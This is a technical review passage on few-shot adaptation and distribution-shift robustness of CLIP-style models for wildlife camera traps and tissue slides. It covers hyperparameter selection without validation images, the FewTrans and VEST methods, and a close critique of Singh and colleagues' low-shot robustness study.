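Accuracy was 34.2 points higher with seven examples from the selector than with none, but much of this gain may come from the selector's training rather than from few-shot learning. The selector is a CLIP encoder that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned on labelled images from the other hospitals, so that patches of the same class get similar feature vectors whichever hospital they come from. A similarly fine-tuned CLIP model gained 32.4 points without Gemini. If the selector works well, most of the seven examples have the correct label, and Gemini could do well by repeating the most common one. The study used 450 images, too few to conclude much from the roughly two-point difference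 between these gains.

To estimate how much a perfect choice of example could achieve, Zhou and colleagues also tried 50 different single examples with each of 77 patches. For 73 patches, at least one example led to the right answer. They take this as a sign of large potential gains, but the task has only two classes, so 50 random guesses per patch would almost certainly include at least one right answer for all 77.

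The image in an example may matter less than the text beside it. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) tested seven models on captioning and found that they relied mainly on the text of the examples and made little use of the images. Models trained on documents that mix images and text learned better from examples than those trained on single captioned images. Captioning is a different task from classification, and these were fairly small open models, several from 2023.

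Tests of newer models are better designed. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026) tests recent open models, including Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma-4, with up to 32 examples. It uses ten different sets of examples for each task and number of examples, and reports the standard deviation across them, so one lucky set can't determine the result. It balances the labels where possible, to keep a model from gaining accuracy just by learning which answer is common. As the title indicates, examples can help a model overcome priors learned in training, which might be useful where a camera trap's pictures look unlike those on the web. But the examples normally come from the same task and setting as the new picture, which for the wildlife team would mean labelling photographs from a camera and then classifying more from the same camera.

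*Instruction Distillation* explores replacing the example images with written instructions. This could suit a team whose cameras keep changing, because a photograph of a margay also brings the background and lighting into the prompt. A written note about the margay's longer tail applies at any camera, provided the tail is in the frame.

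## Choosing settings without validation images

Every adaptation method leaves the developer some settings to choose. Fine-tuning requires choosing a learning rate for the encoder, usually another for the head, the number of epochs (passes through the training images), and which layers to train. Tip-Adapter requires values for its two constants. Developers normally try several values and keep the ones that give the highest accuracy on validation images, which are labelled pictures kept out of training. A wildlife team with 16 labelled photographs per species has none to spare for validation. Accuracy on the training photographs is no substitute, because it tends to keep rising while the classifier overfits.

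### Tuning on images a user would not have

Many published few-shot methods chose their settings using extra labeled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, report that the original Tip-Adapter searched for its constants on the test set, and that the usual 16-shot protocol comes with additional validation images. Recent methods still use extra labels. *LE-GDA* (2026) uses the same validation set whether the classifier trains on one image per class or 16. *LAMP* (2026) includes tests with four training images per class, but its full validation split for the satellite set EuroSAT has 540 per class. When LAMP's search had only one validation image per class, it left out the method's added corrections in 19 of 20 cases.

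Tuning on the test set raises a score partly through luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the test set has 1,000 images. If chance affected each score independently, the best of the 20 would score about 72.7% on average. With 50,000 images, its score would be only about 0.4 points too high. The rest of the gain from tuning is real, but a user without the test labels couldn't have found the better setting.

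Tuning can also change which method looks best, because some methods depend on it more than others. Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the settings that worked best on one dataset to another. Some methods then did up to 21% worse than a linear probe initialized with CLIP's text vectors.

They also trained several methods on 16 images per ImageNet class with fixed settings and no validation images. Wang and colleagues, whose few-shot tests on satellite images and DomainNet appeared earlier, later chose the settings for most methods by accuracy on ImageNet's test images. Both studies used CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder. The shifted average covers ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

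| Method | ImageNet, fixed settings | Shifted average, fixed settings | ImageNet, tuned | Shifted average, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.7% | 57.2% | 66.8% | 57.2% |
| CLIP-Adapter, which adds a small network after the encoder | 68.5% | 50.7% | 71.6% | 58.0% |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 51.7% | 35.6% | 73.4% | 59.9% |
| CLAP, a linear probe (not tuned in either study) | 73.4% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 59.9% |

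With fixed settings, CLAP is 24 points ahead of Tip-Adapter-F on the shifted sets, but the two are level when Tip-Adapter-F is tuned. The fixed settings may happen to suit this encoder poorly, since Tip-Adapter-F stayed slightly above zero-shot CLIP when Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues used a ResNet-50. A careful user would probably get a result between the fixed and tuned ones.

### A wrong step size can look like overfitting

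Many papers report that fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights on a few images fails because the model overfits. Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, trace the failure mainly to the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how the training error changes with that weight. Adam, a popular alternative, also divides each step by an estimate of the usual size of that weight's gradient. With few images, this estimate was too small, so the steps were too large.

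Mrabah and colleagues found that Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as SGD's in one-shot tests on three datasets. When they scaled Adam's learning rate so that the first steps matched, its mean accuracy across six datasets and 1 to 16 images per class rose from 14.5% to 76.0%, compared with 74.9% for SGD. Full fine-tuning with SGD also beat LoRA, CoOp and several other methods that train few weights.

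Lowering Adam's learning rate also restored its accuracy, so the collapse had more to do with step size than with Adam. But developers usually rely on validation images to find out that the learning rate is too high.

### FewTrans and the "validation set illusion"

*Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* introduced the FewTrans benchmark in March 2026. The paper uses "validation set illusion" to mean tuning few-shot methods on large validation sets that a real user wouldn't have.

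Default settings don't fully solve the problem, because the best settings vary between tasks, even within one dataset. For ten one-shot tasks drawn from EuroSAT, the best number of epochs ranged from 15 to 40, and the best encoder learning rate varied by a factor of 25. On a single task, accuracy ranged from about 20% to more than 60% across the settings tried.

FewTrans therefore doesn't pick one setting. The tester finds reasonable values on a separate dataset, trains a model at each point of a grid around them, and averages the class scores of the $N$ resulting models:

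$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)$$

Here $g_i(x)$ is the list of class scores that model $i$ gives image $x$. In one test on EuroSAT, nine settings gave accuracies from 42.5% to 71.0%, with a mean of 60.0%, and averaging their scores gave 70.2%. Averaging needs no extra labels, but the user has to train and run every model. It can also raise accuracy above that of the best single setting, as it did on aircraft pictures (63.4% compared with 61.9%), so a FewTrans score doesn't measure the accuracy of any one classifier.

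The benchmark has ten datasets and draws 600 tasks from each. Most tasks have 2 to 15 classes, with at most ten training images per class and unequal numbers between classes. Two of the paper's findings, mentioned earlier, rest on these averages:

- **The pre-trained model matters more than the transfer method.** With full fine-tuning, five modern networks pre-trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes averaged 77.4% to 78.0%, while DINOv2-base, pre-trained on 142 million images, averaged 85.3%. Among nine ways of adapting CLIP's image encoder, all except the linear probe were between 81.0% and 82.3%.
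- **Simple fine-tuning is a strong baseline.** When the methods could also use CLIP's text encoder, fine-tuning both encoders averaged 82.7% and fine-tuning the text encoder alone averaged 83.8%. The best prompt-learning method, CoCoOp, averaged 81.5%.

FewTrans has no out-of-distribution tests. ImageNet-Sketch is one of its ten datasets, but the models tested on its sketches also train on sketches, so the good results for fine-tuning don't show that fine-tuned models are robust to distribution shift.

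### Choosing settings from the training images alone

Cross-validation is the standard way to tune without a separate validation set. The developer divides the labelled images into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each part. In the FewTrans experiments, five-fold cross-validation led to poor settings when there were few images per class, and cross-validation is impossible with only one image per class.

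Li and colleagues had more success with a simpler classifier, which has only one number to choose. For each class it averages the labelled images' feature vectors to get $\mu_c$, then blends this with the class's text vector $t_c$:

$$p_c = r\,\mu_c + (1-r)\,t_c$$

They chose the ratio $r$ by leaving out each labelled image in turn and classifying it using the others. Over ten datasets and five encoders, this was only about 0.8 points less accurate than choosing $r$ on the test set. This is consistent with the FewTrans result, because accuracy changes little over a wide range of $r$, whereas fine-tuning has several settings and can fail badly if one is wrong.

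CLAP avoids the search altogether. It starts a linear head at the text vectors and adds a penalty for moving each class's weights $w_c$ away from them:

$$\sum_c \lambda_c \lVert t_c - w_c \rVert^2$$

The penalty strength $\lambda_c$ is the average probability that zero-shot CLIP gives the correct class on that class's training images. If CLIP gives ocelot photographs an average of 0.9 for "ocelot" and margay photographs 0.2 for "margay", the penalty is 4.5 times as strong for ocelots. The margay weights are freer to change, as they should be, because CLIP's text vector for that class works poorly. The learning rate and the number of epochs are the same for every dataset.

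Li and colleagues found that CLAP was on average 1.9 points more accurate than the blended classifier, even when they chose $r$ on the test set. A better classifier with default settings can therefore be more accurate than a perfectly tuned but limited one.

In a fair comparison, validation images also have to count as labelled images. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues trained CLAP on eight images per class and compared it with methods that trained on four and validated on four more. CLAP averaged 72.1% over 11 datasets, while the best of the others averaged 70.8%. But with 16 training and four validation images per class, a method that fine-tunes part of the encoder reached 77.1%, two points above CLAP trained on all 20. Setting images aside for validation seems to help only when enough remain for training.

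The wildlife team can't use any of these techniques to find out which settings will work at new cameras, because all its labelled photographs come from the old ones. In the WiSE-FT experiments, some changes of learning rate barely affected ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy by several points.

### Retrieving images from the web

The web has many roughly labelled images from other sources. In *Few-Shot Recognition via Stage-Wise Retrieval-Augmented Finetuning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) retrieved images from LAION-400M with the kind of caption search described earlier. Their method, SWAT, first fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on the retrieved and few-shot images together, then retrains only the head on the few-shot images. They took their settings from earlier work and used the same ones for every dataset.

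With 16 labelled images per class, SWAT averaged 78.2% accuracy on nine datasets, compared with 76.3% for fine-tuning the image encoder on the labelled images alone and 72.9% for CLAP. On 16-shot ImageNet, however, Wang and colleagues found CLAP slightly more accurate than such fine-tuning on both ordinary and shifted images.

The retrieved images differ visibly from the task's images. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two sources apart, and its accuracy averaged 90.2% over five datasets and was 98.5% on EuroSAT. They suggested that future work could still build a validation set from retrieved images. Wang, Liu and Kong did so in VEST, first posted in June 2025.

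### How VEST scores a checkpoint

VEST uses about 50 retrieved images per class for validation. Accuracy on these images works poorly for choosing among checkpoints, the copies of the model saved after every epoch, because it falls as CLIP adapts to the labelled images. Keeping the checkpoint that is most accurate on the retrieved images therefore selects the model before any adaptation. Choosing by training accuracy instead selects the last checkpoint. In a 50-epoch run on 16-shot ImageNet, the checkpoints that did best on the test sets came after epochs 3 to 7.

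Wang and colleagues combine the two accuracies in a score they call gF1. For checkpoint $t$, let $\Delta_{\text{ID}}$ be its accuracy on the training images minus the lowest such accuracy in the run, and let $\Delta_{\text{RT}}$ be the same for the retrieved images. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{gF1} = \frac{2\,\Delta_{\text{ID}}\,\Delta_{\text{RT}}}{\Delta_{\text{ID}}+\Delta_{\text{RT}}}$$

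The harmonic mean is high only if both numbers are fairly high. In this invented example, accuracy on the training images is lowest at the start of the run, at 70%, and accuracy on the retrieved images is lowest at the end, at 50%.

| Checkpoint | Training images | Retrieved images | $\Delta_{\text{ID}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{RT}}$ | gF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After epoch 1 | 76% | 59% | 6 | 9 | 7.2 |
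| After epoch 3 | 82% | 57% | 12 | 7 | 8.8 |
| After epoch 20 | 96% | 52% | 26 | 2 | 3.7 |

gF1 selects epoch 3. An ordinary average of the two accuracies would select epoch 20, and so would their harmonic mean without subtracting the lowest values.

The start and end of this run both score zero, because one of the differences is zero at each. Using gF1 therefore means assuming that some adaptation is worthwhile, since it can't select the unadapted model here even if adaptation only does harm.

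### Choosing how many layers to train

VEST also uses gF1 to decide how much of the encoder to train. Partial fine-tuning freezes the early layers, whose features tend to be general, and trains the last few along with the head. These are the results for CLIP with 16 images per ImageNet class:

| Trained part | ImageNet (ID) | Average of four shifted sets (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Head only (linear probe) | 71.52% | 60.65% |
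| Top layer | 72.30% | 61.17% |
| Top four layers | 73.35% | 61.80% |
| Top eight layers | 73.03% | 61.02% |
| All layers | 72.32% | 59.33% |

gF1 chose the top four layers, which also had the best OOD accuracy in the comparison. Training anything from two to six layers gave nearly the same result, within 0.2 points on the shifted sets.

The last row exaggerates the benefit of freezing layers because it reports full fine-tuning at the final checkpoint, while the partial fine-tuning results use checkpoints chosen by gF1. With a checkpoint chosen by gF1, full fine-tuning reached 72.58% and 60.94%. Stopping earlier therefore accounts for about 1.6 of the 2.5 points between the last row and fine-tuning only the top four layers on the shifted sets.

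### VEST against its rivals

The complete method selects the layers, trains them on the labelled images and about 500 retrieved images per class, and then trains them further on the labelled images alone. The comparison below again uses 16-shot ImageNet. FLYP fine-tunes both of CLIP's encoders with CLIP's original training objective, and DMN-ZS stores features from training and test images.

| Method | Trains on retrieved images | ImageNet | Shifted average |
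|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | No | 72.97% | 59.86% |
| FLYP, tuned on ImageNet's test images | No | 74.33% | 58.24% |
| Top four layers, chosen by gF1 | No | 73.35% | 61.80% |
| DMN-ZS, as its own paper reports | No | 72.25% | 63.80% |
| SWAT | Yes | 73.48% | 63.35% |
| VEST | Yes | 75.39% | 64.24% |

VEST leads on both measures, but on the shifted sets its lead is only 0.4 points over DMN-ZS and 0.9 over SWAT, which does no tuning. The lead over SWAT is probably not due to a lucky draw of labelled images, since both methods' averages on the shifted sets had standard deviations below 0.1 points across three draws.

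Training on retrieved images accounts for 2.4 points of VEST's average on the shifted datasets. The largest gain, 4.7 points, was on ImageNet-Sketch. Searching for class names also returns drawings, so VEST probably trains on some drawings, even though ImageNet-Sketch is meant to test classifiers on a kind of image they haven't trained on.

### When the web has no similar images

VEST's results on other datasets are less favourable. The table gives OOD accuracy, with the ImageNet row repeated for comparison.

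| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | Partial fine-tuning with gF1 | SWAT | VEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's shifted sets | 57.15% | 61.80% | 63.35% | 64.24% |
| DomainNet | 55.80% | 59.50% | 59.48% | 60.58% |
| Living17 | 93.71% | 94.18% | 89.12% | 92.12% |
| Entity30 | 70.25% | 76.18% | 69.40% | 72.40% |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 17.19% | 30.19% | 25.87% | 27.84% |

On Living17, Entity30 and fMoW, VEST did worse than partial fine-tuning, which uses retrieved images only to choose settings. On Living17 and Entity30, training on the retrieved images greatly improved accuracy on the training subtypes but lowered it on the new ones. For fMoW, VEST had only ten retrieved images per class for training and another ten for validation.

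Choosing settings with gF1 was safer. Partial fine-tuning with gF1 beat the last checkpoint of full fine-tuning on all five OOD tests, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. But for full fine-tuning of DINOv2, selecting by accuracy on the retrieved images alone worked better than gF1, with 59.9% on ImageNet's shifted sets compared with 58.5%. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so its head started from random weights. Accuracy on the retrieved images therefore rose at first, and selecting by it no longer picked the unadapted model.

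Tissue slides are a harder case because a caption search for "tumour" may return scans, diagrams and slides from other organs, and none of them would follow Camelyon17's rule that only the central square of a patch determines its label. A drop in accuracy on such images would be weak evidence of how a model would do at another hospital. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised fields may lack suitable public images and suggest using generated ones instead, but they haven't tested this. For medical images, *Few-Shot, Now for Real* (2025) calls for ways to choose models without a validation set.

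A team with labelled patches from three hospitals can instead train on two, compare settings on the third, and repeat this with each hospital held out in turn. It can then train the final classifier on all the patches with the chosen settings. This method requires labels from more than one hospital.

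## A study of low-shot robustness across three datasets

Many of the few-shot results so far come from adapting CLIP to ImageNet's classes, which CLIP already recognises fairly well from their names, unlike the classes in camera-trap photographs and tissue slides. Singh and colleagues, who ran the early experiment with 1,370 wildlife photographs, studied all three kinds of image in a paper for the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2023. They describe it as the first in-depth study of natural distribution shifts in low-shot training. Earlier work had varied the amount of training data, but without recent pre-training and fine-tuning methods.

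The study tests which of the encoders pre-trained on ImageNet is most robust, and whether an encoder pre-trained on much more data is more robust still. It also tests whether methods that improve robustness with a full training set still do so with a small one.

### Datasets, encoders and methods

| Dataset | Labelled training images | ID validation images | OOD test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1, 5 or about 13 per class | 50,000 | Five shifted sets |
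| iWildCam | 1,370, 12,973 or 25,931 in total | 7,314 | 14,961 from new cameras |
| Camelyon17 | 1,500, 7,500 or 15,000 per class | 33,560 | 34,904 from a fourth hospital |

Most of the encoders learned only from ImageNet's training photographs. The self-supervised ones are vision transformers trained with MSN and DINO, and ResNets trained with DINO and SwAV, which trains a network to assign altered versions of a picture to the same cluster. Two others, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called DeiT, were pre-trained with all of ImageNet's labels, so Singh and colleagues left them out of the ImageNet test and used them only on iWildCam and Camelyon17. The encoders pre-trained on larger collections are CLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k.

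For the basic low-shot comparison, the researchers froze each encoder and trained a new head. They then tested five interventions: CLIP itself, LP-FT, WiSE-FT, model soups and RobustViT. RobustViT outlines the main object in each picture without using labels, then trains the transformer so that the pixels that most influence its answer lie inside the outline. They used RobustViT only on ImageNet because a tissue patch has no main object to outline.

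### The head changes the result

Singh and colleagues compared three heads on the small MSN encoder. The first is logistic regression, the ordinary linear probe. The second is a mean-centroid classifier, which works like ProtoNet. The third is Baseline++, which scores each class by the cosine similarity between the image's feature vector and the class's weights. The table gives averages over the three low-shot sizes.

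| Head | ImageNet ID / OOD | iWildCam ID / OOD | Camelyon17 ID / OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 59.0% / 21.5% | 26.4% / 20.0% | 73.9% / 69.7% |
| Mean centroid | 57.5% / 20.5% | 24.3% / 20.7% | 81.1% / 70.3% |
| Baseline++ | 48.6% / 21.1% | 17.7% / 14.6% | 83.6% / 75.7% |

The rest of the study uses the head with the best ID accuracy on each dataset, which is logistic regression for ImageNet and iWildCam and Baseline++ for Camelyon17.

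On ImageNet, Baseline++ is ten points worse than logistic regression on ordinary photographs but almost level with it on the shifted sets. Measured against the curve that Singh and colleagues fitted, Baseline++ has an effective robustness of about +5 points and logistic regression has roughly zero. These values are rough because they come from averages over three training sizes. Both methods use the same encoder, so a paper could report a five-point gain in effective robustness after changing only the head. The cosine score may not be the cause, since Baseline++ also trained on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images, while logistic regression used plain central crops.

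### Which encoder holds up best

The next table shows OOD accuracy with a new head on a frozen encoder, again averaged over the three low-shot sizes, with zero-shot CLIP for comparison. "Small" and "base" are vision transformers with about 22 million and 86 million weights.

| Encoder | ImageNet's shifted sets | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSN, small | 21.51% | 19.99% | 75.67% |
| DINO, small | 19.09% | 19.75% | 85.09% |
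| MSN, base | 22.81% | 19.65% | 78.84% |
| DINO, base | 21.98% | 19.82% | 84.33% |
| DeiT, base (ImageNet labels) | Not tested | 18.57% | 83.24% |
| ImageNet-21k labels, base | Not tested | 16.90% | 81.07% |
| CLIP, base, new head | 27.50% | 19.10% | 77.3% |
| CLIP, base, zero-shot | 57.37% | 16.82% | 51.55% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that, among encoders pre-trained on ImageNet alone, self-supervised transformers generally do better than self-supervised ResNets and supervised networks of similar size, but that no single encoder is best everywhere. The evidence is strongest on Camelyon17, where both DINO transformers beat both MSN transformers by at least five points. The supervised DeiT is an exception to the general rule, beating the base MSN by more than four points at the new hospital, although MSN is three points better at the old ones.

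On iWildCam, the paper ranks the small MSN first at new cameras, but all four self-supervised transformers are within 0.34 points of one another. One more correct answer on a species with two test photographs would raise the per-class average by about 0.27 points, so the ranking could easily change with a slightly different set of photographs. The paper also says that DINO does much better there than CLIP with a new head, but DINO's lead is 3.7 points at the old cameras and 0.7 at the new ones.

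DINO and MSN have an advantage on ImageNet that they lack on the other datasets, because both were pre-trained on its training photographs, without the labels. With new heads, the base MSN beats CLIP by 10.6 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but by only 1.0 on images from iWildCam's old cameras and 1.5 on those from Camelyon17's old hospitals. Familiarity with ImageNet probably explains much of the larger gap. Singh and colleagues list as a limitation that they couldn't test encoders pre-trained on unlabelled camera-trap or tissue images. They add that the training objectives of MSN and DINO may not suit datasets as unbalanced as iWildCam.

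On Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital fell as the number of labels grew. With a frozen DINO encoder, it was 86.4% with 3,000 patches, 83.9% with 15,000 and 82.7% with 30,000. Full fine-tuning on all 302,436 patches gave 81.8%. All the training patches come from the same three hospitals, so a larger set may mainly help the head exploit those hospitals' stains. This would be consistent with Teney and colleagues' finding that, on this dataset, gains at the old hospitals could come with losses at a new one.

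### Why a new head costs CLIP so much on ImageNet

CLIP's accuracy on the shifted ImageNet sets falls from 57.37% to 27.50% when a head trained on a few photographs replaces the one made from class names. The encoder stays frozen, so the drop comes entirely from the head. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also falls, from 67.9% to 50.8%.

Zero-shot CLIP gets its weight vectors from the text encoder, which learned to represent "violin" from web pictures that very likely include drawings and toys as well as photographs. The new head is trained without the class names, so its 1,000 weight vectors must be learned from one to 13 photographs each. If the only violin photograph shows a brown instrument on a red cushion, the weights for "violin" will partly reflect brown and red. Those colours help somewhat with other photographs of violins, but not with a pencil sketch.

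CLIP keeps some of its robustness with a new head. The fitted curve predicts about 17% OOD accuracy at its ID accuracy of 50.8%, so its effective robustness is about 10 points, compared with 30 for zero-shot CLIP. With the new head, CLIP also beats every ImageNet-trained encoder in the table on the shifted sets, despite its lower ID accuracy. But CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder with a new head scored 35.9% on ImageNet and 11.2% on the shifted sets, almost exactly on the curve. Pre-training on captions therefore doesn't guarantee effective robustness once the text-based head is replaced.

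Later results suggest that the loss of robustness comes from discarding the text vectors rather than from training on few photographs as such. In Wang and colleagues' 16-shot tests, a linear probe that started from the text vectors reached 60.65% on four of the five shifted sets, above zero-shot CLIP's 57.15%. Wang and colleagues trained on slightly more images than Singh and colleagues and left out ObjectNet, but neither difference is likely to explain the gap of more than 30 points between their results.

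The class names are far less useful on the other two datasets. On Camelyon17, zero-shot CLIP performs close to chance, and *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) also reports 50.1%. A new head raises CLIP to 77.3%, seven points below DINO. On iWildCam's new cameras, a new head improves on the class names by only 2.3 points.

### Interventions on ImageNet

On ImageNet, every intervention applied to MSN raised OOD accuracy at all three low-shot sizes, by 1.8 to 5.7 points, and RobustViT raised it the most at each size. With the full training set, however, LP-FT, WiSE-FT and model soups lowered OOD accuracy, and only RobustViT raised it, by 1.1 points.

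The gains look much larger when the interventions use CLIP. Adding each method's relative robustness to MSN's accuracy gives these averages on the five shifted sets:

| Method | 1 image per class | 5 images | About 13 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSN, new head | 18.7% | 24.2% | 25.6% |
| CLIP with LP-FT | 23.2% | 39.7% | 44.7% |
| CLIP with model soups | 23.8% | 42.0% | 47.5% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 57.4% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
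| CLIP with WiSE-FT | 57.9% | 58.2% | 58.4% |

On the shifted sets, WiSE-FT is about 33 to 39 points ahead of MSN but only 0.5 to 1.0 points ahead of the zero-shot CLIP model it starts from, so nearly all of its lead over MSN comes from zero-shot CLIP. WiSE-FT improves accuracy more on ordinary photographs, where its effective robustness implies that ImageNet accuracy rose from 67.9% to about 69%, 70% and 72% at the three sizes.

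LP-FT and model soups do much worse here because both start with a head trained on the few images instead of the text vectors. With one image per class, CLIP fine-tuned this way scores 34 points lower than CLIP without fine-tuning.

Singh and colleagues took their results for CLIP with all of ImageNet's labels from earlier papers, and the model soups result uses the coarser ViT-B/32 encoder, so these figures are a weak basis for comparing low-shot CLIP with fully trained CLIP.

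### Interventions at new cameras

Singh and colleagues report that interventions on MSN often fail to improve robustness on iWildCam. This follows from their rule that both effective and relative robustness must be positive. With 25,931 photographs, LP-FT raised MSN's accuracy at new cameras by 6.2 points, from 23.5% to 29.7%, which would be a useful gain for a wildlife team. It still counts as a failure because its effective robustness was −1.0, meaning that accuracy at the old cameras rose more than it usually does with a gain of that size at new ones.

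The result also depends on the encoder. LP-FT applied to DINO had positive effective and relative robustness at all three low-shot sizes, though its effective robustness was only 0.5 to 2.0 points. The table shows accuracy at new cameras, with the CLIP figures averaged over two runs.

| Method | 1,370 photographs | 12,973 | 25,931 | 129,809 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN, standard training | 14.2% | 21.3% | 23.5% | 40.0% |
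| DINO with LP-FT | 18.4% | 27.1% | 30.2% | 42.7% |
| CLIP with LP-FT | 19.9% | 23.9% | 29.8% | 33.9% |
| CLIP with model soups | 16.8% | 22.7% | 25.1% | 35.1% |
| CLIP with WiSE-FT | 22.9% | 31.6% | 35.4% | 44.9% |

WiSE-FT with CLIP is best in every column, and Singh and colleagues found that it was the only intervention to improve robustness at every training size on this dataset. At the two smaller sizes, WiSE-FT and LP-FT with CLIP have nearly the same accuracy on images from the old cameras (19.8% and 19.9% at the smallest size, 31.8% and 32.6% at the next), but WiSE-FT is 3.0 and 7.6 points better on images from the new ones.

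The low-shot columns and the last column use different baselines. "Standard training" means training a new head on a frozen encoder at the three smaller sizes, but full fine-tuning with all 129,809 photographs. At 25,931 photographs, LP-FT beats MSN's standard training by 6.2 points, a gap that includes the benefit of fine-tuning the encoder. With the full set, where the standard model is also fine-tuned, LP-FT is 0.2 points behind. Singh and colleagues conclude that robustness with a full training set may not carry over to a small one, but part of the difference between these two results comes from the change of baseline.

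### Is it the averaging that helps?

WiSE-FT's lead over LP-FT on iWildCam could come from either of two differences between the methods in this study. WiSE-FT averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and with CLIP it fine-tunes from the text-based head, while LP-FT starts from a head fitted to the training images.

The MSN experiments separate the two, because there WiSE-FT averages the linear probe with the LP-FT model that grew out of it. The difference between WiSE-FT and LP-FT is then the effect of averaging alone, in points of OOD accuracy:

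| Dataset | Smallest set | Middle set | Largest low-shot set | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +2.2 | +2.9 | +2.7 | −0.3 |
| iWildCam | −0.3 | +1.3 | −2.6 | −5.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +5.2 |

In low-shot training, averaging clearly helps only on ImageNet. On iWildCam it hurts more than it helps, and on Camelyon17 it makes little difference until the full training set is used. Averaging with CLIP could behave differently, because it starts from a zero-shot model rather than a linear probe. Still, these results make it doubtful that averaging alone explains CLIP's success at new cameras.

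WiSE-FT with CLIP succeeded on Camelyon17 without weight averaging. Singh and colleagues tried three values of $\alpha$, the share of the fine-tuned weights in the average, and chose the one with the best ID validation accuracy. They chose $\alpha = 1$, which uses only the fine-tuned weights.

| $\alpha$ | ID, low-shot average | OOD, low-shot average | ID, full set | OOD, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
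| 0 (zero-shot CLIP) | 50.5% | 51.6% | 50.5% | 51.6% |
| 0.5 | 61.3% | 60.0% | 75.7% | 70.6% |
| 1 (fine-tuned CLIP) | 91.2% | 87.7% | 99.5% | 94.3% |

The usual mixing value of 0.5 would have lowered the score at the new hospital by almost 28 points. Mixing in the zero-shot weights makes sense when the zero-shot model is good, but here that model barely distinguishes tumour from normal tissue. The result labelled "WiSE-FT" on this dataset comes from ordinary fine-tuning that starts from a text-based head.

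The results in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) fit the same pattern. The best $\alpha$ for CLIP was 0.8 on iWildCam and 0.9 on the satellite images of fMoW, where zero-shot CLIP is also weak. Even with these tuned values, WiSE-FT brought only limited OOD gains. A team whose images CLIP recognises poorly should probably try values of $\alpha$ well above 0.5.

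### What helped on Camelyon17

Once averaging is ruled out, the starting head is the main stated difference between "WiSE-FT" and LP-FT on Camelyon17. These are the two-run averages at the new hospital:

| CLIP method | 3,000 patches | 15,000 | 30,000 | 302,436 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-FT | 80.8% | 76.8% | 71.0% | 87.7% |
| Model soups | 76.2% | 78.7% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Fine-tuning from the text-based head ("WiSE-FT") | 88.9% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 94.4% |

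The text-based head surprisingly helps, even though it performs at about chance on its own. Kumar and colleagues' argument implies that starting from such a badly fitting head should distort the encoder's features and give worse results than LP-FT.

The LP-FT runs look faulty. Their accuracy at the old hospitals falls from 87.6% with 3,000 patches to 76.1% with 30,000. More images from the same hospitals shouldn't lower accuracy, and a new head on the frozen encoder averaged 84.9%. Poorly chosen training settings are one possible cause. Singh and colleagues also multiply the text-based head's scores by the scaling factor CLIP learned in pre-training. Larger scores can produce larger updates to the encoder, so the two methods may have trained at quite different speeds even with the same learning rate. If so, some of the text-based head's advantage doesn't come from the words "tumor" and "normal".

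At the low-shot sizes, fine-tuned CLIP is 8 to 10 points better than MSN with a new head, but only 2 to 5 points better than DINO with a new head. Training a head on frozen DINO features also takes much less compute than fine-tuning all of CLIP. When Singh and colleagues applied LP-FT and WiSE-FT to DINO, both methods lowered its accuracy at the new hospital by 0.7 to 4.4 points across all three low-shot sizes.

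The paper gives conflicting figures for WiSE-FT with CLIP at 3,000 patches. The table with MSN as the reference lists a relative robustness of −4.9 points, which implies an accuracy of 74.2%. The table with DINO as the reference implies 88.6% for WiSE-FT and 74.2% for LP-FT, and the two-run averages also put WiSE-FT near 89%. The MSN table probably lists LP-FT's result under WiSE-FT. The higher figure also fits the paper's statement that WiSE-FT with CLIP improves robustness at every size.

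### Validation images and repeated runs

Only the training sets are low-shot. Singh and colleagues chose training settings and checkpoints by accuracy on the ID validation sets, which are much larger than the smallest training sets. On iWildCam, the validation set has 7,314 photographs and the smallest training set has 1,370. The corresponding counts are 33,560 and 3,000 patches on Camelyon17, and 50,000 and 1,000 photographs on ImageNet. A wildlife team with 8,684 labelled photographs would be unlikely to train on only 1,370 and keep the rest for validation. Training on most of them would probably help far more than careful tuning, since going from 1,370 to 12,973 photographs raised MSN's accuracy at new cameras by seven points.

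Tuning was also unequal. On iWildCam and Camelyon17, CLIP's fine-tuning settings were chosen from 12 combinations of learning rate, number of epochs and weight decay. The ImageNet-trained encoders used one combination per dataset that had worked well in general. This may have favoured CLIP somewhat, though evidently not enough for LP-FT to perform well.

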